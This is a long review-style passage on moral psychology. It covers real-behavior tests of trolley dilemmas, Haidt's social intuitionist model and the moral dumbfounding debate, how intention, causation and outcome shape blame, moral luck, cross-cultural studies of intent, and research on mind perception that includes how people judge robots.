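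A later experiment by Gold's group added a version of the footbridge case in which participants could save five children's meals by dragging a photograph of another child into the path of the threat. As usual, more people judged the sacrifice permissible in the switch version than in the footbridge version, but the proportion who made the sacrifice did not differ significantly between the two. People's judgments of how right the act was did help predict what they did.

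### Electric shocks to people

Bostyn's group later used human victims in two studies with 794 participants in total, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025). Each participant faced three people who were working with the researchers and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. To do this, the participant had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. The shocks were real, which meant using volunteers as victims, something the group had earlier said would distort the dilemma.

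Two weeks earlier, participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas, including a trolley case and one about whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the bomb would also hit a kindergarten. These answers moderately predicted the real choices, according to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, although Bostyn himself calls the connection "only very modest". The mouse data were also compatible with a relationship of about this strength.

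The first study varied participants' distance from the people who might receive the shock, and the second varied those people's gender. Neither distance nor gender significantly affected the choices. The distance result fits Greene's personal-force experiments, in which distance also mattered little when the agent didn't have to push anyone.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Bostyn adds that the first decision didn't help predict the second. Both can be true if one option was much more popular. If 79 percent of people chose it each time and the two decisions were unrelated, about a third would still switch. The switching rate therefore doesn't show by itself why people switched. Their stated reasons are better evidence, and most of those who switched said they wanted to spread the pain more evenly.

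Other explanations also fit neither the utilitarian nor the deontological label. Some participants thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone would suffer more than either member of the pair. They were thinking about consequences that a count of victims would not capture. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave the matter to fate. They gave the deontological response without mentioning any rule against harm.

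Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain and left far more time between the two sets of answers. His 301 online participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new task, a trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses unless the participant diverted it onto a side track, where it would destroy a different number of bonuses. People who had always given the utilitarian answer in the earlier study were about 13 percentage points more likely to save the larger number of bonuses in every scenario.

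This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in some scenarios one track was empty and the best choice cost nobody a bonus. When Dickinson included only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the gap fell to about 7 points and was not significant by the usual two-sided test. He also found that people who did well on a cognitive reflection test, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers, chose the utilitarian option more often. He suggests that cognitive reflection, rather than personality, may connect the two sets of choices. Some of the relationship may therefore reflect how carefully people think through a problem.

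### Probes, predictors and measures

Plunkett and Greene argue that much of this debate misses the purpose of the dilemmas. They compare the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion helps psychologists understand vision even though it doesn't measure how well anyone sees. In the same way, the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases would need explaining even if everyone gave the same pair of answers.

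This defense works for research on how people judge such cases. Weak prediction of conduct doesn't count against the personal-force experiments, which compared judgments of different versions of a story. But the defense doesn't fill the gaps in the evidence for Greene's theory, such as the failure of cognitive load to make utilitarian answers less common. It also doesn't justify conclusions about how people act. In the experiment with the photographs, the familiar contrast appeared in people's judgments but not clearly in their actions.

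The dilemmas can also show how people judge others, as Michał Białek, Martin Turpin and Jonathan Fugelsang argued in another commentary on the mouse experiment. Bostyn and Roets agree. Few people will ever make life-and-death decisions, but many will judge the doctors, officials and soldiers who do. When researchers study those judgments, it doesn't matter whether the people making them would act the same way.

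Sacrificial dilemmas are poor predictors of how an individual will act. The best evidence is the shock experiment, which found only a limited relationship between people's answers to the dilemmas and their behavior in a situation designed to resemble them. There is little reason to expect a stronger relationship in situations that resemble the dilemmas less. The dilemmas are no more reliable for predicting what proportion of people will act, since the hypothetical versions underestimated utilitarian choices with the mice and overestimated them with the meals.

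Sacrificial dilemmas measure at most one part of a person's ethical outlook, their attitude to instrumental harm, and they measure it more clearly when researchers separate aversion to harm from concern for outcomes. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale adds impartial concern for others, but its two subscales cover only utilitarian thinking. Neither subscale measures the wish to share pain fairly over time, the main reason participants in the shock experiment gave for changing their minds.

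## Intuitive verdicts and the reasons given for them

Participants who changed their minds in the shock experiment explained why. Their explanations are useful evidence only if people know why they judge as they do, and Haidt doubts that they usually know. He compares a person explaining a moral verdict to a lawyer building a case for a client, whereas Kohlberg and his followers had pictured people as judges who weigh the evidence before deciding.

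### The social intuitionist model

Haidt's social intuitionist model has six processes, or "links". He thinks four of them account for most moral judgment and the other two are rare.

Suppose Ana hears that her neighbor Tom has moved his elderly mother into a care home, and immediately feels that this was wrong. Haidt calls this the intuitive judgment link. When her husband asks what was wrong with it, Ana looks for reasons, and recalls that Tom's mother raised him alone and that his house has a spare room. This is the post hoc reasoning link, because Ana has already reached her verdict. When she gives her husband these reasons, he pictures the old woman eating by herself and starts to feel that Tom behaved badly. This is the reasoned persuasion link. In Haidt's view, Ana's argument works by giving her husband a new intuition, and its logic matters little. Ana's sister hears only that Ana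 disapproves of Tom, and soon disapproves of him too, through the social persuasion link, which needs no reasons.

The two rare links would let Ana change her own mind in private. In the reasoned judgment link, she might start from a principle she accepts, that nobody has to give up a job to nurse a parent, and conclude that Tom did nothing wrong. Haidt expects this mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. If Ana's intuition was strong, she may say that Tom did nothing wrong and still feel that he did. In the private reflection link, she might imagine lifting Tom's mother out of bed at three in the morning before a day's work, and feel sympathy for him. This new intuition competes with the old one, and Ana may follow the stronger of the two or use a principle to choose between them.

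Haidt accepts that reasoning affects moral judgment, but he claims that it does so mostly when people argue with one another, and that people seldom overturn their own intuitions by reasoning on their own. This makes the model harder to test than it first seems, because an experiment in which one person's argument changes another's verdict is compatible with it.

Most of the research Haidt cited was about other kinds of judgment, and he offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. In one of the studies, students with strong opinions about the death penalty readily accepted research that supported their view and found fault with research that didn't. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, notes that most demonstrations of this bias involve beliefs about oneself, such as how smart or healthy one is. People often have no personal stake in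 a moral judgment. But the review reports that moral verdicts can bias later reasoning, for example about whether a procedure was fair.

### Verdicts that people can't explain

Haidt's most famous evidence comes from an interview study he ran with two colleagues. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which describes the study, is a departmental report from Lund University that never appeared in a journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, students at the University of Virginia judged the Heinz dilemma, which the researchers expected them to reason about, as well as a story about incest and one about cannibalism. The researchers also asked them to drink juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach and to sign away their souls after death.

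In the incest story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged every reason the students gave for condemning them. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer could point to the contraception. At first 20 percent of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. Many of the others, Haidt writes, eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He and his colleagues used the term moral dumbfounding for cases where a person stubbornly, and with some puzzlement, keeps a verdict after running out of reasons for it. Haidt argued that if the reasons had produced the verdict, people should have given it up when they ran out of reasons.

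People's ability to explain their verdicts also depends on the principle involved. In 2006 Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser had people judge pairs of cases that differed in one respect and then justify any difference between their two verdicts. About eight in ten could explain why they judged a harmful action worse than a harmful failure to act, and about six in ten could explain why they judged harm by physical contact worse than harm without it. Only about a third could explain why they judged harm used as a means to an end worse than harm that was a side effect. The rest were probably not applying that distinction consciously. Being able to state a principle doesn't show that someone applied it consciously, because they may have worked it out only when the researchers asked.

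Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed in 2012 that people will even defend positions they never took. They asked 160 volunteers in Sweden to rate how far they agreed with statements in a survey on a clipboard, such as that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When the volunteers turned the page and turned it back, a slip of paper had come away and exposed a statement with the opposite meaning next to their original rating. The researchers then asked them to explain some of their answers, including two reversed in this way. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued coherently for it. The researchers call this failure to notice the change "choice blindness."

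Choice blindness shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of how someone reached a verdict, but not that the original ratings came from intuition. A volunteer could have thought carefully about surveillance, forgotten the details, and then assumed that the altered answer on the page was hers.

### Whether the participants had reasons

Haidt's interpretation of the incest interviews assumes that the students accepted the story as harmless. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were on a scale from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (average 83), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

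The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's group had done. Twenty-one condemned the act, and none of the 19 who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their verdict. All 21 said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences, but 15 also said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, most said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or thought they had to assume that no harm occurred. Haidt had complained that Kohlberg's interviews, in which a stranger questions every answer, produce unnaturally reasoned judgments. His own interviews may have had the opposite effect, by making people give up reasons they still believed.

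In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count how many people were truly dumbfounded. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and excluded anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody suffers. That left 14, of whom four had condemned the siblings. After an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, only one of the four both still condemned them and could not justify it. Royzman's group therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

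However, the students might have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong, just as Haidt suggested that people believe life begins at conception because they already oppose abortion. Royzman's group accept this possibility but reply that people who sincerely expect harm still have a reason for their verdict, wherever the expectation came from. This answers the claim that people have no reasons. But Haidt's main claim was about what causes verdicts, and a belief that follows a verdict can't have caused it.

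Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested the causal question more directly. They suggested that people condemn the siblings for taking a risk, as they would condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. In a version in which Julie and Mark are cousins, the more likely people thought harm had been, the more wrong they rated the act (a correlation of 0.64). In a further experiment, 636 people read either three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing, or three neutral ways events could have differed, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Those who read about possible harms rated the cousins' act more wrong (5.04 versus 4.57 on a seven-point scale). The same manipulation had a similar effect with a story about cannibalism. Both effects were small (d = 0.23 and 0.29), and the experiment shows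 only that thinking about risk can make a verdict harsher, not what produced the verdict in the first place.

### How common dumbfounding is

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have done most of the later work on dumbfounding. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports new interviews about four scenarios. In these interviews, people admitted to having no reason for their judgment 17 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the task to a computer, the figure was 20 percent in a college sample and 16 percent in an online one.

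In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues then challenged Royzman's method of exclusion. A person may endorse a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. Someone who doesn't feel like a swim because it is too much effort may readily agree when a friend adds that the beach will be crowded. In their largest study, 125 of the 502 participants saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Royzman's criteria would have excluded 66 of them for having a reason to condemn the act, although they didn't condemn it.

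McHugh's group therefore excluded people only if they had also mentioned the reason before anyone suggested it. For harm, they also required consistency, so a participant who objected to risky acts in general had to object to boxing and contact sports. The consistency requirement is too strict, since a person can reasonably think that siblings should not risk their family relationships but that boxers may risk a broken nose.

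The measured rate of dumbfounding depends heavily on the criteria used. In the same sample of 502, 88 people (17.5 percent) said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. With Royzman's exclusions the number falls to nine (1.8 percent), almost exactly Royzman's own estimate. With McHugh's exclusions it is 69 (13.7 percent). The two research groups agree fairly well about what people answer but disagree about when an endorsed reason counts as someone's own. By either count, most people who condemn the siblings are not dumbfounded.

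McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for dumbfounding outside the West. Among 181 Indian participants, 18 percent admitted having no reason in the incest case, 24 percent in the cannibalism case and 26 percent in a footbridge case. About half did so in at least one of four scenarios, as did half of a small Chinese sample. Royzman's group had expected dumbfounding to be rarer in more traditional societies because, under Haidt's later moral foundations theory, people there have a wider range of moral concerns to appeal to. The results don't show this. The footbridge result also suggests that dumbfounding isn't limited to taboos. However, participants who claimed to have a reason had to type it out, so by the third or fourth scenario some may have denied having one to save effort.

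### Arguments that change verdicts

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people the incest story together with an argument in the siblings' defense. The weak argument was that the siblings' lovemaking added to the love in the world. The strong one was that people feel disgust at incest because it once led to birth defects, so the disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. Some participants answered immediately and others had to wait two minutes. The strong argument made people more tolerant than the weak one did, but only if they had waited.

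A persuasive tone or a wish to please the experimenter would not explain why the difference appeared only after a delay. The participants seem to have used the time to assess the argument. Haidt described the experiment in his 2012 book *The Righteous Mind* and accepted that the delay had allowed people to judge against their first inclination. But the participants had not thought of the argument themselves, so the result also fits his reasoned persuasion link.

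In 2019, Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman reduced this problem by giving people a question instead of an argument. They used the veil of ignorance, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose without knowing which of those affected they will be. Participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people in the footbridge case and said what they would want. Pushing the man would give them a five-in-six chance of surviving, and not pushing would give them one in six. They then judged the ordinary footbridge case. More than a third approved of pushing, compared with roughly a quarter of people without the exercise.

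In seven experiments with 6,261 people altogether, the researchers found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between two charities. Control conditions indicated that neither perspective-taking in general nor merely thinking about probabilities explained the effect. Huang and Greene later worked with other colleagues to apply the exercise to the question of whether a younger or an older patient should get the last ventilator. It moved people toward saving the younger patient in one study and in a replication with 1,276 people. The shift was largest among older participants, who otherwise opposed favoring the young. People reached the new verdict by their own thinking, although they might never have asked themselves the question without a prompt.

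### How often reasoning causes a verdict

None of these experiments measures how often people reason their way to a moral verdict in ordinary life. The closest they come is the share of people who give up a verdict after meeting arguments against it, which is low in the incest case. In Royzman's interviews, none of 19 people gave up the verdict. In McHugh's study, 379 of 502 people condemned the act at first, and 27 of those 379 (7 percent) stopped after reading the counterarguments. Stanley and colleagues cite a study of other dilemmas in which people rarely changed their minds after considering opposing reasons and often became more confident. They also cite evidence that reminding people of a principle they accept can change many people's judgments.

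These figures support Haidt's view that people seldom abandon a verdict once they have it, but not his stronger claim that reasoning rarely produces verdicts, because someone who reasoned carefully to a conclusion might resist counterarguments just as firmly. The incest case is also a poor basis for generalizing, since few people have to think before they judge it. Reasoning may matter more where intuitions are weak or conflict, as Haidt allows.

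A verdict can also be quick because the person did the reasoning long ago. McHugh and colleagues argue that people can learn a moral rule by deliberating and apply it so often that it becomes automatic. A woman who once worked out that repeating a friend's secret is a betrayal may now disapprove the instant she hears a colleague do it. Researchers who timed her answer would count it as an intuition.

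## How intention, causation and outcome determine blame

Suppose a woman named Grace stirs white powder into her friend's coffee, and the friend dies. According to the path model, which Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe published in 2014, people decide how much to blame her by answering a series of questions. They first ask whether Grace caused the death, since her friend may have had a heart attack. If she did, they ask whether she meant to. If she meant to, they ask for her reasons, because a good reason can reduce the blame. If she didn't mean to, they ask whether she should have prevented the death and whether she could have, which depends partly on whether she could have foreseen it.

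### Four versions of a poisoning

Liane Young and her colleagues wrote a story for their experiments in which Grace and a friend tour a chemical plant. The friend asks for sugar, and Grace finds a container of white powder beside the coffee machine. The researchers vary what the powder is and what Grace believes it is from the label.

| | The powder is sugar and the friend is fine | The powder is poison and the friend dies |
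|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| Grace believes it is poison | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

The accident and the attempt are the informative cases because Grace's belief and the outcome support opposite verdicts. Someone who judged only by outcomes would condemn Grace in the accident and excuse her in the attempt.

Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) used eight stories with a similar design but varied the agent's belief and desire separately. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and either expects the heat to burn it or doesn't. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. A separate group of 160 people answered each question. The table shows the share of the variation in average ratings between versions of a story that each factor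 explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behavior? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People judged wrongness almost entirely by what the agent believed and wanted, but the harm also affected blame and punishment. Belief mattered more than desire throughout. Cushman finds this intuitive, because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous even if you wish the guest no harm. The exact percentages apply only to the stories tested, and a death might affect judgments more than a burned hand.

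Cushman's participants blamed people who tried to cause harm and failed, and gave a little blame to people who caused harm by accident. The first finding conflicts with older theories, which treated causing harm as a precondition for blame.

In a further experiment, the partner lets go of Jenny's metal but then picks up another hot piece and gets burned anyway. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people assigned her less blame and punishment in this version than in the one where nobody got hurt, even though her intention and her failure were the same in both. Cushman proposes that two processes compete. In one, people start from a harm, look for whoever caused it, and clear Jenny when they find another cause. In the other, they start from her act and evaluate her state of mind. If there is no harm, the first process doesn't start, so her bad intention dominates the verdict. A simpler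 possibility is that when a story ends with a burn, people may take "How much should Jenny be punished?" to mean punished for the burn, which she didn't cause.

Judgments about causation may also explain some familiar moral distinctions. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions mainly because they see the person who acts as more of a cause of the harm. They also found that people judge harm used as a means to a goal worse than harm caused as a side effect because it seems more intentional.

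How unintended harm increases blame is less clear. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, scanned people's brains as they judged harmful acts. Those with more activity in areas linked to empathy for pain judged more severely. This suggests that sympathy for the victim adds to the condemnation, although a correlation can't establish that it does.

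### Disrupting judgments about belief

Young's group has studied the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others believe. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) briefly disrupted this area with magnetic pulses. They also stimulated a nearby area as a control, as MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* explains. Disrupting the junction made people judge attempted harms as more permissible. This would be expected if the area supplies information about beliefs, because when Grace gives her friend sugar, thinking it is poison, only her belief counts against her.

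Later studies have been less consistent. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015, *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*) passed a weak current through the junctions on both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, current in one direction reduced blame for failed attempts, as in Young's study, while current in the other direction increased blame for successful harms. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016, *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*) note that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of attempted harms and sometimes mainly judgments of accidental ones, and suggest that the area contributes to moral judgment in more than one way. The stimulation studies support a causal role for the area but don't yet establish what that role is.

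### The side-effect effect

In the path model, people decide whether an act was intentional before they decide how much to blame the agent. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found evidence that blame can also influence judgments of intention. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of those who read this story, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 percent said he helped intentionally.

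In both stories, the chairman foresees the side effect and does not care about it. In a second experiment, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers into the line of fire in one story and moves them out of it in the other. The harm was called intentional by 77 percent of people, and the help by 30 percent. Across the two experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional.

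The result is among the most reliable in the field. The review *The Knobe Effect* lists replications with many other stories and in other cultures and age groups. *Many Labs 2* repeated the chairman story and found a very large effect (d of about 1.75).

Researchers disagree about the explanation. Knobe thinks people's moral evaluation of the side effect influences whether they count it as intentional. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people talk this way but doubt that it shows what people mean by "intentional". They suggest that people call the harm intentional to convey that the chairman is to blame, because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. However, Knobe's participants also rated the chairman's blame directly, so they didn't need the word "intentionally" to express it.

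Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argues that morality isn't essential to the effect. In his view, people regard a harm as a cost that the agent accepts to get a benefit, and they think of accepting a cost as intentional. In one of his examples, a man orders a large smoothie, learns that it now costs a dollar more, and says he doesn't care. People tend to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. They are less inclined to say that he intentionally got a free cup that came with the drink. The example shows that a side effect can seem intentional when nobody has done anything wrong, but moral disapproval could still play a part in the chairman's case.

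Guglielmo and Malle objected to the yes-or-no question. When they let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did, most said that he harmed the environment knowingly. The yes-or-no question doesn't offer that answer, so some of the people who said "intentionally" may have meant only that he knew what would happen.

### Whether the wish to blame comes first

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that a bad outcome or an unlikable agent often makes people want to blame, and that they then exaggerate the agent's causal role and control to justify the blame. This resembles Haidt's view of moral reasoning, but Alicke's account covers people's judgments of fact as well as the reasons they give.

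In Alicke's best-known experiment, a young man named John speeds home and has a car accident that another factor also helps cause. He is hurrying to hide something from his parents, either an anniversary present for them or a vial of cocaine. People were more likely to name John as the main cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) also describes experimental evidence that moral judgments can affect causal ones.

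John's motive has no obvious bearing on whether his speeding caused the crash, which is why the experiment supports Alicke. But a defender of the path model can reply that motive is evidence about how he drove. Someone with cocaine to hide may be more desperate, and so drive more recklessly, than someone with a present to hide. People who reason this way may be mistaken, but they haven't decided to blame John first and then judged causation to fit.

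Malle's group found that when people learned something bad had happened and could ask for more information, they tended to ask first about causes and intentions, then about reasons if the act was intentional or prevention if it wasn't. This shows what people want to know, but not whether they interpret the answers fairly. Alicke could accept this and still argue that someone who already dislikes John will interpret the facts against him. In *Mental States*, a review of when mental states matter, Kupfer et al. (2026) also allow for "backwards inference" from outcomes to what the agent had in mind.

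### Lucky and unlucky drunk drivers

Cushman gives the example of two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink together and drive home on slick roads. Both lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and 15 years in prison. Yet they made the same choice, and the girl was in Peter's way only by chance. Philosophers call this moral luck. It is a puzzle because many people believe both that Peter deserves more blame and that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control.

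Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people judge someone more harshly when bad luck leads to a worse outcome. In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he is still standing there when she returns, and in the other he has drowned. People who read only one version judged the mother whose son drowned more harshly, with a d of 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. Among people who read both versions, the effects fell to 0.24 and 0.47, and 87 percent blamed the two mothers equally, but only 64 percent gave them the same punishment. A story about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead produced similar results, with 83 percent assigning equal blame and 55 percent equal punishment.

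People who see both versions side by side may want to look consistent, but the same pressure applied to the punishment question, and many of them still punished the unlucky agent more. So most people don't hold the pair of beliefs that creates the puzzle about blame, though a large minority do about punishment.

These results partly conflict with Cushman's, in which outcomes affected blame about as much as they affected punishment. Kneer and Machery found that blame ratings followed the same pattern as wrongness ratings. One possible reason is that in their main comparison each participant answered all the questions, whereas Cushman gave each question to a different group. Someone who has just rated an act's wrongness may give a similar rating for blame. The stories also differed. Both of Kneer and Machery's were about carelessness, while many of Cushman's agents expected or wanted to cause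 harm.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the outcome matters to people who see only one version because hindsight makes the accident seem more likely, which makes the mother seem more negligent and so more deserving of condemnation. They asked 566 people what the mother had known and believed, and the answers hardly differed between the two versions. But people who were told that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 percent, compared with 47 percent among those told that he hadn't. They were also more inclined to say that the mother should have realized the danger.

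The order of the questions weakens this conclusion. Participants judged the mother before estimating the probability, so some may have raised their estimate to fit their earlier judgment, as Alicke would expect. Either way, the comparison matters in practice because jurors and neighbors normally learn of only one outcome.

### Intention in ten societies

Almost all of this research comes from large industrialized societies. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) covers 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Participants heard stories about a theft, a blow, the poisoning of a village well and the breaking of a food taboo. In some versions the agent acted on purpose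 or had a motive to do it, and in others the agent acted by accident or had a motive not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the agent should be punished, and what others would think of the agent.

Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant among the Himba, who are herders in Namibia, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. With about 32 people per society, a nonsignificant result doesn't show that intent made no difference. Intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft and seven for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, a result that was not quite significant. The societies differed most over theft and least over the food taboo. In Western samples, too, intentions count for less in judgments of taboo or impure acts than in judgments of harm.

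Barrett and colleagues tentatively suggest that the way people in industrialized societies weigh intent may reflect fairly recent norms, not an inherent feature of human moral judgment. As a possible explanation for Yasawa, they point to mental opacity norms, which have been reported in that part of the Pacific and forbid speculating about other people's reasons in some contexts. People who follow such norms may understand intentions well but consider it improper to base a judgment on them.

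The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings measure moral judgment at all. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, he points out that the Yasawans gave similar, mild ratings to every act, including poisoning a well, perhaps because they thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. He adds that the theft in the story is among strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Barrett replied that some, much or even all of the variation might come from differences in how people interpreted the stories. Sperber's point about the middle of the scale doesn't explain the Himba result, since he says the Yasawans differed from the other groups in this respect.

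Fieldwork in Madagascar suggests another reason why people may seem to ignore intention. *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, by Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch, reports that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. The punishment falls on innocent people, and the whole community must repair the damage. Yet the same people understand the role of intention when they discuss other wrongs, and they can apply it to incest too. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people are considering two issues at once: who is to blame, and what would become of society if incest were possible. If an interviewer asks only how bad the act was, the answer could concern either issue.

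## Which beings count morally, and how people judge machines

To decide how much to blame Grace, people ask what she knew and intended. They don't ask this about the powder because they don't think it has a mind. They also assume that her friend can be wronged. Psychologists call a being that can be wronged a moral patient, and they use the term mind perception for attributing mental capacities to a being. Many psychologists think mind perception strongly influences which beings people blame and which they want to protect.

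### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people online to compare 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the participant. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

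Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or telling right from wrong. Participants saw the characters two at a time and marked on a five-point scale which was more capable of it. Six more surveys asked for personal judgments, including which character it would be more painful to harm and which would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The researchers analyzed 2,399 completed surveys.

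They then looked for groups of capacities whose scores rose and fell together from one character to the next, and found two, which they called experience (hunger, fear, pain, pleasure) and agency (self-control, morality, memory, planning). Hunger had a loading of 0.97 on experience, where 1 is a perfect match, and only 0.15 on agency. Self-control loaded heavily on agency and weakly on experience. Consciousness, pride and thought loaded about equally on both.

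Adults scored high on both experience and agency, and the dead woman scored low on both. The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, while God scored high on agency and very low on experience. According to *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, the robot Kismet scored below adults on both, with a larger gap on experience. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state scored low on agency and in the middle on experience. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) suggests that people disagree about whether these two can feel anything, though a middling average could also mean that most people were unsure.

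Agency and experience predicted different moral judgments. Across the characters, judgments that a character deserved punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Kurt Gray concluded that people hold a being responsible if they think it has agency, and grant it rights if they think it has experience. He later based a general theory, called dyadic morality, on the pairing of a harmful agent and a suffering patient.

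These correlations are based on 13 characters and don't show which judgment comes first. In 2013 Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Wegner found that people attributed more mind to a vegetative patient, a robot and a corpse when someone in the story harmed them on purpose. So people may sometimes attribute a mind to something because they already see it as a victim, much as Alicke thinks they exaggerate John's part in the crash because they already want to blame him.

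The placement of God may also partly reflect the participants' culture, since 70 percent of them were Christian. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, which compares Fiji and North America, notes that the idea of a God who knows everything but feels neither hunger nor pain is common in Abrahamic traditions and may be much less common elsewhere.

### How many dimensions there are

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that Gray's design had people compare beings, although the question was how people group capacities. Someone who ranked the characters on joy never had to consider whether joy goes with pain. They therefore had each participant judge one being on 40 capacities. In their first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot, which were chosen because people disagree about what they can do. The last study covered 21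 entities, from an adult to a stapler.

All four studies produced the same three groups of mental capacities, which the researchers called body (hunger, pain, fatigue), heart (pride, guilt, self-restraint, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, working toward a goal). These groups split both of Gray's dimensions. Self-restraint and memory, which Gray counted as agency, are in different groups, and so are pain and pride, which Gray counted as experience.

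The body group may partly reflect the choice of a beetle and a robot. In the first study, doing computations had a loading of −0.73 on body, so people tended to think that beings that could compute couldn't feel hunger. With 21 entities this loading shrank to −0.40, but the three groups remained. When Weisman's team applied Gray's method to their own 40 capacities, they still got Gray's two dimensions. They suggest that people may use one framework to compare beings and another to think about what a mind consists of.

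Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three, but grouped the capacities differently: affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction, which includes perceiving, learning and communicating. He thought agency had always been a mixed category because it combined planning with memory and emotion recognition. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* reports three groups in its first experiment, and two when the researchers set the analysis to produce two. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports Gray's two dimensions, except that morality was grouped with experience.

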